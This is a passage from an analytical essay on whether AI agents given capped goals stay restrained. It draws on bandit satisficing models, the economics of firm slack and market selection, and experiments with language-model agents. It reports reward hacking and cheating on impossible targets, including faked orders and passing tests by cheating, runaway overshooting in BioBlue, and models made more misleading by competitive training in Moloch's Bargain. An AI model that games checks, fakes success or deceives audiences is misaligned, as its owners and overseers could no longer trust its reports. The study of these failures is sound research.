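With a target of 0.45, email is good enough and the agent keeps using it. With a target of 0.60, both options fall short, and the rule makes the agent favour the one it has tried less. As the agent telephones more customers, the telephone's value soon falls below email's, so the agent switches back, and it alternates forever. In the long run, each option's share is proportional to 1/(S − r), which gives 75 percent email and 25 percent telephone. A more unrealistic target makes the agent use the worse method more often, and at a target of 1.0 the telephone's share rises to about 42 percent.

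Shinriki and colleagues explain this behaviour by rewriting the rule as an estimate:

q(i) = (1 − ρ(i)) × S + ρ(i) × r(i)

The agent acts as if every option would meet the target until it has used a large share of its attempts to learn otherwise. After it abandons an option, that option gradually starts to look attractive again, although its record has not changed. In a simulation with a target of 0.6, the estimate for an abandoned option with a true success rate of 0.2 drifted back up to 0.6.

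They ran 1,000 simulations with eight options each and measured regret, the total amount that an agent loses by not always choosing the best option. Takahashi and another colleague had earlier proved that regret stays finite under this rule if the target lies between the best option and the second best. With a target of 1.0, which essentially no option could meet, regret kept growing at a constant rate.

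In the simulations, an agent that started with a target of 1.0 and lowered it in response to evidence had much lower regret than one that kept the original target. The adjusted rule caps the target according to how likely it still is that some other option matches the best one so far. In the example, 20 telephone calls are enough to lower the target from 0.60 to about 0.55, and at that level the rule chooses email. After 50 calls with the same success rate, the target would be about 0.50, which is what email achieves. *Neural Risk-sensitive Satisficing in Contextual Bandits* (Ito, Takahashi and Kono, 2025) applies the same basic rule with neural networks, and it performed well with a fixed target that the agent could reach.

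Switching back and forth between email and telephone calls is only wasteful, but exploration becomes dangerous if one of the options is a cheat. Suppose the agent could also fake customer orders, which always counts as a success. If the target is 0.45 and email already meets it, the agent never tries faking. If the target is 0.60, email and telephone calls both have negative values. An untried option has a value of 0, which is higher, so the agent tries faking next. It then keeps faking orders because no other option meets the target.

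### Human text or the structure of the task

The bandit example shows that an agent can cheat on an impossible target without having learned anything from people. The same is true of the gambling plans in the shop example, because a goal that counts only success or failure rewards risk whenever failure is likely. Training on pass-or-fail tasks adds to the pressure to cheat. GRPO, for example, gives its highest score to a single pass in a group of failures. If the tests can't be passed honestly, that pass is a cheat, and training makes such cheating more likely.

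Training on human text also seems to matter. Anthropic reports that Claude's emotion vectors are largely inherited from pretraining, although later training changes when they become active. A model that has read many stories about desperate people may have learned that desperate people cut corners. Steering with these vectors changed how often the model cheated while the tasks and their tests stayed the same, so task structure cannot be the whole explanation. Both explanations can hold at once, since the task may make cheating the only way to pass and the inherited pattern may influence whether the model cheats.

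People in the word game lied mostly when they had narrowly missed the target, which suggests a way to test whether models cheat because they imitate people or because of the structure of the task. If a test rewards only a complete pass, cheating gains just as much whether a program fails one test or nine out of ten. An experimenter could give a model impossible tasks in which honest work passes either most of the tests or very few, while keeping cheating equally easy and equally hard to detect. More cheating after near misses would point to imitation of people, and similar rates would point to the structure of the task.

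The answer affects what a developer should do. If imitation is the main cause, then training on text that shows people handling failure calmly might help, as Anthropic suggests. If the structure is the main cause, a calmer model would still be trained on a score that rewards cheating but not honest failure, and enough of that training could bring the cheating back.

### An acceptable way to fail

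If demand collapses and the shop can earn only $1,200 honestly, it cannot reach even a modest-looking target of $2,000 without gambling or cheating. An agent that cares only about reaching the target has nothing to lose by gambling the shop's capital or inventing sales. As in the earlier gambling game, an agent that wanted as much money as possible would have less reason to gamble, since it would still prefer $1,200 to $900. In bad months, the capped goal can therefore lead to worse behaviour than an open-ended one.

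The owner could reward partial success, so that $1,200 is worth more than nothing, or lower the target when the evidence shows it is out of reach. Someone other than the agent should judge that evidence, because an agent that can lower its own target by reporting a bad market has a reason to report one.

The owner could also reward honest reports of failure, but a reward large enough to deter cheating can leave little reason to try. Suppose that success earns 1 point and that a fake success escapes detection 80 percent of the time. If detected fakes score 0, cheating earns 0.8 on average, so an honest report must earn more than 0.8 to be the better choice. With a report worth 0.8, an agent that has a 70 percent chance of succeeding honestly, and reports any failure, earns 0.94 on average. That is only 0.14 more than it would get by giving up at once, and a penalty for length or effort could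 cancel the difference. Penalizing detected fakes allows a smaller reward. If an honest report earns 0.2, a penalty above 3 points makes the report the better choice, because 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, and an agent with a 70 percent chance of honest success still has good reason to try. Better detection reduces the penalty needed. If half of all fakes are detected, a penalty above 0.6 points is enough.

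## What people, firms and AI agents do when they exceed the target

In a good month, the shop agent may reach its $2,000 target by the twentieth, with ten days, some spare cash and part of its computing budget left. Its next actions test whether its ambition is limited, because an agent that uses the leftovers to expand has not stopped. Researchers have long studied firms in this position, and they disagree about whether a surplus makes managers relax or expand.

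### How slack arises and what it is for

Cyert and March described a firm as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders and others, each of whom must receive enough to stay. Suppose a firm takes in $10 million and could keep everyone for $9 million. The remaining $1 million is slack. Nobody knows the exact minimum, and while the firm meets its targets, nobody has much reason to look for it. One department keeps an extra assistant, another pays slightly more than it must, and costs rise towards income without anyone planning it.

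Slack cushions bad years and also reduces conflict between departments. If the sales department wants many varieties of a product and the factory wants long runs of one, a large warehouse lets both get what they want. Slack also allows experiments that nobody could justify in a tight budget. MIT Sloan Management Review's *If You Cut Employees Some Slack, Will They Innovate?* reports that 3M traces the Post-it Note to its 1948 decision to let employees spend 15 percent of their paid time on side projects. This is the company's own account of a success, and failed side projects rarely get such publicity.

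Critics reply that slack weakens the incentive to innovate and encourages wasteful research. Nohria and Gulati (1996), in *Is slack good or bad for innovation?*, argued that both sides are right, because more slack means more experiments but less discipline over them. To illustrate, let s be the amount of slack, from 0 to 1, and suppose the number of experiments is proportional to s and the share that managers supervise properly is 1 − s. Useful innovation is then proportional to s(1 − s), which is zero at both ends and highest in the middle. Nohria and Gulati found this inverted U in survey data on 264 departments of two multinational corporations. Two companies are a small sample, and a department that innovates may also attract a bigger budget. Still, up to the peak of the curve, departments with more slack innovated more, which would be surprising if a surplus simply led people to rest.

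### Managers who prefer a quiet life

Better evidence of rest comes from firms whose managers had more job security. In the 1980s, many American states passed laws that made hostile takeovers harder, so managers who let profits slip were less likely to be replaced by a buyer. The laws reduced the pressure on managers to make full use of their firms' existing resources, without making the firms richer.

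Such a law covers every firm incorporated in the state, wherever its factories are. Two factories in New York face the same local economy, but if one belongs to a firm incorporated in Delaware and the other to a firm incorporated in California, Delaware's 1988 law protects only the first firm's managers. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, compared many such factories between 1976 and 1995 to get these estimates.

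| Outcome | Change after the law |
|---|---|
| Production workers' wages | up about 1% |
| White-collar wages | up about 4% |
| Yearly chance that a firm closes or sells a plant | down about 2 percentage points, from about 9% |
| Yearly chance that a plant is newly built or bought | down 1 to 2 percentage points, from nearly 7% |
| Size of the firm | no clear change |
| Return on capital | down about 0.8 percentage points |

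Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that the average manager prefers avoiding trouble to building an empire, since empire builders would have opened more plants once they were safer. Closing a plant means layoffs and arguments with unions, and opening one means finding a good project and upsetting the balance of power inside the firm. Managers may also pay higher wages to avoid conflict with staff. The only sign of expansion was in head offices and similar units, where employment rose by roughly a tenth.

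Karpoff and Wittry (2015) later criticized this method in *Institutional and political economy considerations in natural experiments*. Earlier laws in 38 states had strongly protected managers until a Supreme Court decision in 1982, so managers were protected in many of the years classified as unprotected. Some firms had also lobbied for their own state's law, and many had other defences against takeover. When Karpoff and Wittry controlled for these factors, the results of nine earlier studies changed substantially.

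Plant openings and closures were not among the outcomes they retested. Bertrand and Mullainathan had also repeated their analysis on data from 1987 onwards, which avoids the problem with the earlier laws, and found that both openings and closures still fell. That check does not deal with firms' other defences, so the quiet life is a plausible but not secure reading of the data. The quiet life may also depend on weak competition, the subject of the next section. Giroud and Mueller (2009) found in *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?* that the laws hurt performance only in industries with little competition.

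### Managers who spend the surplus on growth

In *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (1986), the economist Michael Jensen expected managers with spare cash to expand the firm rather than rest. He defined free cash flow as the cash left after a firm has funded every project that would earn more than investors could get elsewhere. Shareholders would therefore do better to receive this cash, but managers have reasons to keep it. A larger firm gives them more power, their pay tends to rise with sales, and growth creates jobs they can promote people into. Keeping the cash also spares them from having to ask investors for money and defend their plans.

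Jensen's main example is the oil industry. Crude prices rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s, then demand fell, which left oil companies with a lot of cash and too much capacity. By 1984, the ten largest had a combined cash flow of $48.5 billion. They kept exploring for oil, although estimates of what they got back for each dollar spent ranged from less than 60 cents to 90 cents. They also bought businesses they knew little about. Mobil bought a retailer, and Exxon bought an office equipment maker.

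Jensen concedes that some of these purchases failed through bad luck, and a poor result alone is not enough to show why a manager made an investment. Share prices are better evidence because they respond before the result is known. Between 1975 and 1981, oil companies' shares tended to fall when they announced more exploration, while industrial firms' shares tended to rise when they announced more investment. Investors apparently thought the oil companies had no good use for the money they were spending.

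The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Jensen wrote about firms with a lot of cash and few good projects, while Bertrand and Mullainathan studied the average manufacturer after a change in the law that brought in no cash. A manager might buy other companies in the first situation and avoid hard decisions in the second. But even firms offer little reassurance to someone who hopes that an AI agent will ease off once it succeeds. Some firms rest when they have more than enough, others expand, and some become more likely to break the law, as the previous section described.

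### What could take the managers' place in an AI agent

Most of the reasons people ease off after exceeding a target don't apply to an AI agent. A manager may avoid a fight with the union to spare himself unpleasant weeks. An agent doesn't have that reason, but it may still stop early because training penalized length or because it learned the habit from human text. A single agent with a single instruction also has no coalitions to bargain with each other. Such bargaining could appear in a company of agents like MiniCorp if the head of advertising were told to look after advertising and the head of finance to look after cash, but nobody seems to have tested whether such agents pad their budgets.

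The reasons for expanding carry over better to AI agents. Pay and promotion don't motivate a program, but extra resources can help it pursue either an open-ended or a capped goal, as discussed earlier. Agents may also expand because they imitate business writing.

Developers also build agents to work when they would otherwise be idle. *IdleSpec* (2026) describes the time an agent spends waiting for its tools as an "underexploited computational resource" and has the agent draft plans in the meantime. *GenericAgent* (2026) has an agent choose its own maintenance and self-improvement tasks when its user has been away for more than 30 minutes. The developers restricted it to inspection, reports, building tools and local changes that it can undo, and prohibited payments and publication. Such an agent keeps working after it finishes its job because its developers designed it to, regardless of its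 goal.

### Two language models that overshot

Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini to keep an internal level near a target, much as a body keeps its temperature steady. At each of 100 steps, the model chose how much to consume, which raised the level. The level also changed at random, by between −5 and +3 in the simplest task, so consuming about one unit per step was enough to hold it steady. If the level got too high, the model could only consume nothing and wait for it to fall.

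Each unit consumed earned 1 point. Whenever the level was more than 10 units from the target, the model lost 10 points for every unit of distance. Each model ran each task ten times. Both models mostly succeeded when they had one level to control, but with two independent levels, both often drove one level far above its target of 100, in many cases after managing well for dozens of steps.

GPT-4o mini produced the most extreme run. By step 30, the second level was about 300 units above its target. The model then raised its consumption in increments of 5, with a few interruptions, from 15 units to 325 at step 99. The level ended 10,978 units above the target. Meanwhile, the model kept the first level close to where it should be.

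The model was not maximizing its score, although the paper's title calls such behaviour "runaway-optimiser-like". The 325 units at step 99 earned 325 points but added 3,250 to the penalty for that step alone. The same was true in another task, where the model could harvest 10 units per step, divided as it liked between two resources. Each resource earned fewer points per unit the more of it the model already had. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku soon put everything into the first resource and finished with totals of 1,076 and 154. The reward formula gives about 254 points for that harvest. An even split of the same 1,230 units would have earned about 337 and avoided a separate penalty for imbalance. Telling the models that balance raises the score helped but did not fully prevent such runs.

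Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several explanations, including that the models were continuing the pattern of their recent actions instead of responding to the level. Amounts that go up by five resemble a number sequence that a language model would continue, and the investment agents that drifted from their goals also seemed to copy their own past actions. Another possible explanation is that training had taught the models to treat more reward as better whenever they were unsure. The scoring may have encouraged this, because the models were prompted to "optimise for the best rewards" but were given separate scores with no total, and only the consumption score could be positive.

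Two changes to the experiment would help to decide between these explanations. The first is to hide the model's earlier actions, which it doesn't need because the current level is enough to choose a sensible action. The escalation should then disappear if self-imitation is the cause. The second is to remove the point for consuming. If the models still overshot, that point could not be the reason.

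A clear penalty for excess did not reliably restrain these two models. How often they failed is unclear, because Pihlakas and Kuriakose published their logs and selected examples but no overall failure rates. Both models were small and date from 2024, and the paper's February 2026 revision added no newer ones. Nobody appears to have published a repeat with models from 2026. Those may well do better, since newer models resisted drift much better in the investment fund.

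### Agents with no task

Researchers can also study what an agent does with spare time by giving it no task. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) gave ten models, most of them small or old, access to the files of a simulated public service, such as a hospital planning its ward staffing. In 1,800 runs, they set no task and used prompts such as "Do what you want." The agent could read and write files, run code, or end the run at any time, up to a limit of 50 turns.

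In 80.3 percent of these runs, the agent wrote nothing but continued until it ran out of turns or time. In only 2.7 percent of runs did the agent read at least five of the service's files and then stop without writing any. Reading was the most common activity, and much of it was rereading. The agents rarely tried to test the limits of the environment. They neither expanded nor rested, since they used nearly all of their allowance without producing anything.

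Some of the agents were probably waiting for instructions. In about a third of the runs, the agent wrote in its reasoning that it needed an instruction, but the setup gave it no way to ask. An agent that wanted to please an absent user would look idle in this setup.

When the prompt did set a task, which was to write a short summary of the files, the experiment came closer to showing what happens once a target is met. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the summary and finished in three turns, while Llama-3.1-8B kept rewriting its summary for all fifty turns. Neither model was obviously aiming to do more than the task required, and the only difference may be whether the model detected that the task was done.

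Stronger models were more active in an earlier experiment. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) gave six leading models of the time a memory and a way to message an operator, and ran each model three times. In seven of the 18 runs, including all six with GPT-5 and o3, the agent set itself a project. One o3 agent invented a variant of an algorithm modelled on ant colonies, wrote a program to test it, and checked the code for mistakes, although it had no way to run it. In four runs, the agent did experiments on its own thinking. In the other seven, including all three with Claude Opus 4.1, it philosophized about its nature.

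These models had no chance to rest, so the experiment does not show that they dislike it. The program restarted the agent after every response, and the prompt included the instruction that it "must proactively choose what to explore". The agents also had no money or computing power to gather, so the experiment could not show whether they would seek either.

The agents in Masumori, Doi and colleagues' *OpenLife* (2026) did have money. Six agents, four based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, ran for about twelve weeks with internet access. Each model call cost them part of their budget, and an agent that ran out would "die". The researchers deleted a standard instruction against seeking resources and self-preservation, and told the agents that they were artificial life. None earned enough to support itself. One sold a book of its essays for $5, the first income any of them had earned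 unaided.

From 9 May, the researchers paid each agent $15 a day, an arrangement similar to proposals to give AI systems inexpensive things they want (see the section on AI designs). The number of messages fell, although the agents still started a large share of them on their own initiative. The fall doesn't show that the agents were content, because the $15 was also a spending limit and the researchers kept changing the software. An agent that pays each time it thinks will think less when it has less to spend. Masumori and colleagues report that they saw no attempts to seize resources or escape containment, but they add that people monitored the agents and could halt them, so this doesn't guarantee safety.

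None of these experiments ran the test for a capped goal proposed earlier, which gives an agent a target, lets it succeed early and then measures what it does with its remaining resources. The test would need to give the agent a clear way to finish and a way to consult its owner, because otherwise an agent that is stuck or waiting would look the same as one seeking more.

### Taking the surplus away

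Jensen's remedy for wasteful growth was debt. A manager can cancel a promised dividend, but creditors who don't get their interest can take the firm to bankruptcy court, so borrowing forces the firm to pay out its spare cash. More simply, the shop's owner could have the program that withdraws the agent's access at $2,000 also move any surplus to the owner's account each month. It would then matter much less what the agent would have done with the surplus.

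Taking all of the surplus would also remove the buffer against bad months. Suppose the shop's monthly earnings average $2,300 with a standard deviation of $400. It will miss $2,000 in about 23 percent of months. If the owner lets the agent hold back $500 from good months and count that towards a bad one, a month that starts with the full reserve ends in a miss only about 2 percent of the time. The agent then has fewer occasions to gamble or cheat. The owner therefore has reason to leave the agent some slack, but should fix the amount in advance and keep the reserve where the agent can use it only to cover a shortfall.

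## Whether competition removes limited ambition

Suppose the shop's owner withdraws the surplus every month while a rival lets its agent reinvest everything. The rival grows, and the owner may eventually have to copy it or close. If competition generally works this way, limited ambition will disappear no matter how well designers build it. Economists have argued since 1950 about whether competition leaves only maximizers. Their answers depend on conditions that a training run meets better than most markets do.

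### The selection argument

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that economists can explain which firms survive without assuming that anyone maximizes. Firms that make profits stay in business and firms that make losses disappear, whatever their managers intended. He compared firms to travellers who leave Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has gas stations. Before long, every car still moving is on that road.

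On this account, a firm needs a positive profit to survive, but that profit may be far below the maximum. The firm has to do better than its actual competitors, so when every firm makes little effort, the best of them still wins. Long survival may not be a sign of skill. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss a coin every second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss is no longer ahead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing.

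Milton Friedman made a stronger claim in 1953, that economists could treat surviving firms as if they maximized profit. He allowed that business decisions might come from "habitual reaction, random chance, or whatnot" (quoted in *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization*). But he argued that firms whose behaviour happened to match profit maximization would prosper and expand, while the rest would lose resources.

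The economist Sidney Winter examined this claim in his dissertation, finished in 1964. In *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* (2016), he recalls building simple models of an evolving industry and finding that Friedman's conclusion depended on several assumptions Friedman had not mentioned.

One condition is that firms keep their habits. If a firm prospers by accident and does something different the next year, its growth does not spread the behaviour that made it prosper. Satisficing helps meet this condition, because satisficing firms keep their methods while profits are satisfactory. *Satisficing, Selection, and the Innovating Remnant* (Winter, 1971) later combined satisficing firms and market selection in one model.

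Conditions must also stay stable. Winter and his co-author Richard Nelson pointed out that the most profitable way to run a firm may change with the market, so the habits selection has favoured may stop being the right ones. Finally, selection needs time. *Evolutionary Logics* describes simulations in which weaker strategies often survived because they were established early, and a model in which the best results came increasingly from luck over time, so selection eventually worked against the most skilled firms.

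### Models in which maximizers fail

In *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, Dutta and Radner (1999) proved that under certain assumptions, a firm that maximizes profit is sure to go bankrupt eventually. By profit they mean the expected present value of all the firm's future payments to investors. Holding money in reserve protects the firm against losses but keeps that money from investors. Because each extra dollar of capital earns less than the one before, a maximizing firm pays out everything above a certain level, and a run of losses eventually exhausts the reserve that remains.

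A firm that pays out less than it earns on average can let its reserve grow without limit, and it may survive forever. In a simple case of the model, its chance of ever failing is

P(failure) = e^(−2μy/σ²)

where y is the current reserve, μ is how much the reserve grows in an average month after payouts, and σ is the standard deviation of monthly earnings. If the reserve grows by $100 a month on average and σ is $400, a firm with $1,000 in reserve has a 29 percent chance of failing at some point. With $5,000, the chance is 0.2 percent.

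Investors will fund a non-maximizing firm if its business can pay them the going rate of return with money left over. Dutta and Radner then suppose that new firms of every type arrive each year. Because maximizers keep failing while some of the other firms never fail, the maximizers' share of surviving firms falls towards zero.

The result requires random earnings, diminishing returns to capital, a risk of bankruptcy, and firms that differ in how profitable they could be. Dutta and Radner found that when start-up costs are unrecoverable, Friedman's argument works only if anyone can copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit. They considered that unrealistic. It is unrealistic for a concrete plant but less so for software, since a company can start a thousand copies of a trained model in minutes, although it cannot copy a rival's customers or reputation as quickly.

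*Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (Blume and Easley, 2002) reached the opposite conclusion from different assumptions. Its firms face no random losses and can grow only by reinvesting their own earnings. A maximizer then drives out an equally patient rival if it consistently earns a higher return. When patience differs, the outcome depends on the return multiplied by the owner's patience, which is the weight the owner gives to next year's consumption relative to this year's. An owner with a return of 1.08 per dollar and a patience of 0.98 has a product of 1.058, and beats one with a return of 1.10 and a patience of 0.95, whose product is 1.045. When Blume and Easley added outside investors, some non-maximizing firms survived because people with mistaken expectations kept funding them.

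Both papers give reason to doubt that limited ambition survives competition, though they disagree about maximizers. Dutta and Radner's survivors hold more capital than profit maximizers would, and Blume and Easley's winners are those who reinvest most effectively. Schaffer, in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, adds that a firm with market power can outlast maximizers by giving up some profit to hurt them more than it hurts itself. An AI agent that survived in any of these ways would not maximize profit, but it might still gather resources or attack its rivals, which is what the safety researchers fear.

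### Differences between real firms

If selection were quick and strict, firms in the same industry would be much more alike than they are. Bloom and Van Reenen, in *Why do management practices differ across firms and countries?*, cite a study of narrowly defined American industries in which plants at the 90th percentile produced four times as much per employee as plants at the 10th. Differences in inputs such as machinery explained only half of the gap.

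For *Measuring and Explaining Management Practices Across Firms and Countries*, Bloom and Van Reenen (2007) surveyed 732 medium-sized firms in the United States, France, Germany and the United Kingdom. Better-managed firms were more productive, more profitable and more likely to survive, so selection favored good management. Yet a long tail of extremely badly managed firms remained. Bloom and Van Reenen calculated that weak competition and families handing control to the eldest son together accounted for about half of this tail. In later work, Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen attributed about 30 percent of productivity differences between firms to management.

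Firms in more competitive markets tend to be more productive. This may be because competition removes less productive firms, or because it pushes firms to improve. *Why Is Productivity Correlated with Competition?* (Backus, 2020) separates these explanations using American census data on ready-mix concrete plants from 1982, 1987 and 1992. Concrete starts to harden once it is in the truck, so plants compete only with others nearby. This allowed Backus to compare hundreds of local markets within one industry.

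He tested for selection in three ways. He checked whether productive plants won more of the business where competition was stronger, corrected the productivity figures for the plants that had closed, and examined which plants accounted for the difference. If competition works by eliminating the worst plants, the least productive end of the range should change most. None of the tests showed stronger selection in competitive markets, even though about a third of plants disappeared between one five-year census and the next, which gave selection plenty of opportunity. All of them suggested that plants became more productive in response to competition. Unproductive plants did close more often, but competition did not strengthen that tendency enough to explain the pattern.

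Backus found limited evidence that plants in competitive markets specialize more and invest more in management. This fits the earlier finding that managers with secure jobs become less diligent. It also means that the shop's owner may abandon restraint long before bankruptcy would force the change. A company that sees a rival's agent earning more can raise its own agent's target the same day.

### How fast selection works

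One equation allows a comparison between selection in markets and selection in training. If two types have shares s₁ and s₂ and grow at rates g₁ and g₂, then

d/dt ln(s₁/s₂) = g₁ − g₂

Suppose maximizing firms grow two percentage points a year faster than satisficing ones, and each type starts with half the market. The maximizers reach 90 percent when their share is nine times that of the satisficers, which takes about 110 years (the natural logarithm of 9, about 2.2, divided by 0.02). If the maximizers start with a thousandth of the market, they need about 345 years just to reach half. Few markets stay the same for that long, and firms rarely keep a two-point advantage.

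The same equation describes an idealized training process in which a strategy's probability grows at a rate equal to its success rate minus the average. Take the paperclip strategies with success rates of 0.90 and 0.999. If the agent uses the more reliable one in 1 of 1,000 attempts at first, the ratio has to rise from 1/999 to 1:

ln(999) / (0.999 − 0.90) = 6.907 / 0.099 ≈ 70

The two strategies are even after about 70 units of training time, and the more reliable one reaches 99 percent after another 46. The length of a unit in hours depends on the size of the updates and the speed of the computers. But a developer can fit a great many updates into a few weeks, whereas firms report results once a quarter.

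The idealization assumes that training strengthens a rare strategy as readily as a common one. Under REINFORCE, in the simplest case with one adjustable number for each strategy, the log of the ratio of the strategies' probabilities changes at a rate of 2p(1 − p) times the difference in success, where p is the probability of the more reliable strategy. If p starts at 0.001, that strategy takes about 5,100 units instead of 70 to become as likely as the other. The idealization also ignores finite sampling. In groups of eight attempts, a 1-in-1,000 strategy appears in fewer than 1 percent of groups. A language model's strategies also share billions of parameters, so strengthening one changes others in ways the equation does not capture.

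Whether the difference is positive or negative matters even more than its size. With the earlier deduction of 0.12 for gathering extra resources, the more reliable strategy falls 0.021 behind, so the process that would have spread it if it were ahead makes it rarer.

### Selection within training

Training satisfies Winter's conditions better than most markets. The parameters carry over exactly from one update to the next, so whatever training has strengthened persists until something changes it. The scoring program can apply the same standard throughout a run, and a run has time for thousands of updates. The survival of badly run firms for decades is therefore little reason for optimism about how long a low-scoring habit will survive in a model.

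Training selects for the score, and a score can come from a competition. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), El and Zou trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over audiences with sales pitches, political campaign statements or social media posts about news events. For each product, candidate or event, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people with different personalities, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the message that the majority preferred. In a second version, they also trained it to predict what the audience members had thought of each message.

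Another model, GPT-4o, checked the results for false or harmful content, and human evaluators checked its accuracy. These results are for the second version of the training.

| Task | Model | Contests won against its untrained self | Misleading messages before | Misleading messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
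| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Populist rhetoric and encouragement of harmful behaviour also increased in both models. Although the prompts instructed the models to stay truthful, one trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description did not mention, and another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

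The gains also appeared with human readers. El and Zou showed people pairs of product descriptions, one written by the trained Llama and one by the untrained Llama. The participants preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2 percent, almost exactly the rate in the simulation.

The paper's headline figures sound more alarming than these. The 188.6 percent rise in disinformation is an increase from 1.7 to 4.8 percent of Qwen's posts. For sales and elections, the abstract also pairs a gain from one training run with a rise in harmful content from another. Llama's social media posts became more accurate, and Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading while producing almost no extra sales, so dishonesty did not always rise with success. Still, nine of the ten combinations of model and harmful behaviour got worse, even though nobody had asked the models to behave that way.

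Two features of the experiment help explain the result. The audience saw only the messages, so it could not reward accuracy it had no way to check. Each message was also judged against another rather than against a fixed standard, so no pitch was good enough to end the training signal. El and Zou trained each model on the data only once, so their experiment does not show how far the trend would go.

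The experiment is about honesty. It offers no direct evidence that competition makes a model seek more resources, because the models only wrote messages and had nothing to acquire. But the mechanism carries over to ambition. If an agent with money and tools wins more contests by overstepping its limits, and the audience can't see it doing so, training on the winners will strengthen that behavior.

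### What developers and buyers choose

Developers choose which models to release and customers choose which to use, and neither group wants an agent that abandons half-finished work. Commercial pressure therefore works against the early stopping described earlier, but its effect on limited ambition depends on the job. A customer who pays to have a program repaired gains nothing if the agent goes on to acquire more computing power, and may have to pay for it. But when the job is to earn money, the customer would usually rather have $5,000 than $2,000.

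Surveys suggest that companies want more agents and also want to keep them under control. According to Digital Commerce 360 (2026), all 500 senior executives in a survey by CrewAI planned to expand their use of agents in 2026. CrewAI sells software for building agents, so it has a commercial interest in that finding. The executives also named security and reliability among their main concerns.

Other surveys found much less interest in agents that work alone. Gartner (2025) surveyed 360 managers of business software in May and June, and only 15 percent were considering, testing or using agents that need no human oversight. At the end of that year, Fortune (2025) reported that executives tended to keep agents away from customers and critical work. For sensitive work, 77 percent of companies in G2's *Bounded Autonomy* let AI only assist and required human approval. Workers seem to agree. In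 a January 2026 survey of 1,000 Americans who use AI in their jobs, reported in SalesTechStar's *Only 17% Say Workplace AI Is Reliable Without Human Oversight*, 70 percent said that reliability comes from having a person check the work.

The software company Jitterbit asked customers which criteria influence their final decision to buy, allowing up to three answers each. Accountability came first, at 47.3 percent, ahead of speed of implementation at 42.6 percent and total cost at 36.5 percent. Of these figures, that is the closest to evidence about purchases, but it is self-reported, and buyers who say they value accountability may still renew the contract with whichever agent finished more jobs. Jitterbit also sells the kind of product it asked about.

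A seller could test this by offering two versions of the same agent, one of which asks for approval before spending more than a set amount, and comparing how many customers renew each. If customers pay extra for the version that asks, there is demand for restraint. If they switch the approvals off after a month, the survey answers mostly expressed intentions that customers didn't act on.

Even a favourable result would be evidence about oversight more than about goals. An agent that asks permission at every step would satisfy customers even if it were pursuing an open-ended goal. The demand for human approval protects limited ambition only indirectly, by letting people refuse when an agent asks for more than the job needs.

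### Competition among deployed agents

Suppose two agents each run a shop that starts with $10,000 of capital and earns 5 percent a month. One agent pays out its $500 profit every month, and the other reinvests everything. After two years, the second shop has about $32,000, or 76 percent of the two shops' combined capital. The first shop is still a success by Alchian's standard, since it makes a profit every month. But the agent without a limit controls a growing share of the resources, which is a concern even if every restrained agent survives.

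The restrained shop may also come under pressure if its rival uses its size to buy more cheaply and cut prices. Dixon (2000), in *Keeping up with the Joneses*, modelled firms that have aspiration levels and compete in pairs. In this model, a firm must aim for at least the economy's average profit to survive in the long run. Competition therefore sets a minimum target, which rises when other firms improve. If an owner fixes the target at $2,000 while comparable shops earn $2,600, investors may put their money elsewhere.

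However, the first owner still receives $500 a month and can use it to open another shop with another agent, also limited to a fixed target. The business as a whole can then grow about as fast as its rival without any of its agents expanding anything. Customers and investors reward or punish the company, and an ambitious company can be made up of agents with limited ambition. People decide whether to expand, as many supporters of limited ambition want.

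Those decisions take time, and the share equation gives a rough estimate of how quickly the delay would reduce a company's share. If human approval lowers a company's annual growth by one percentage point, going from an equal split to 90:10 against it takes about 220 years. If approval lowers growth by ten points, the same shift takes 22 years. This kind of restraint can last in industries where approval is a small part of the work, but it is much more fragile in areas such as high-speed trading, where waiting for a person would cost most of the profit.

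A market of agents could also come to resemble a training run if every week companies copied the most profitable agent, including its instructions and notes, and dropped the others. Successful habits would then spread quickly and accurately, which would be close to Dutta and Radner's exception of instant and unlimited copying. The agents in the twelve-week experiment with real money were far from this, since they could not support themselves.

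### Reliability, compliance and rules

A common argument that limited ambition can survive competition is that markets also reward reliability and compliance. The surveys partly support this, but reliability and compliance can favor opposite behavior. A customer who cares only that ten paperclips arrive will prefer the agent that first secures extra wire, money and machine time. Only compliance rules out the extra resources, so restraint depends on buyers or regulators who care how the agent got the result.

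The law can change which behaviour pays. El and Zou note that the people who deploy these systems bear few of the costs of deception unless a court holds them liable. In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive sales practices, and some of the trained models' pitches might have broken it. Suppose that misleading customers lets a company grow two points a year faster, but that it has a 5 percent chance each year of a penalty that costs it 40 percent of its business. Losing 40 percent reduces the logarithm of the company's size by 0.51, so the risk lowers its average growth by 0.05 × 0.51, or about 2.6 points a year, and it grows more slowly than an honest rival. If the yearly chance of a penalty is 2 percent, the reduction is only about 1 point, and the dishonest company grows faster.

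Rules can also protect restraint by requiring it of every competitor. In Alchian's account of competition, a firm only has to beat its actual competitors, so a spending limit that binds every shop agent need not put any shop at a disadvantage. This protection fails when some competitors don't follow the rule, for instance because they operate across a border or expect not to be caught.

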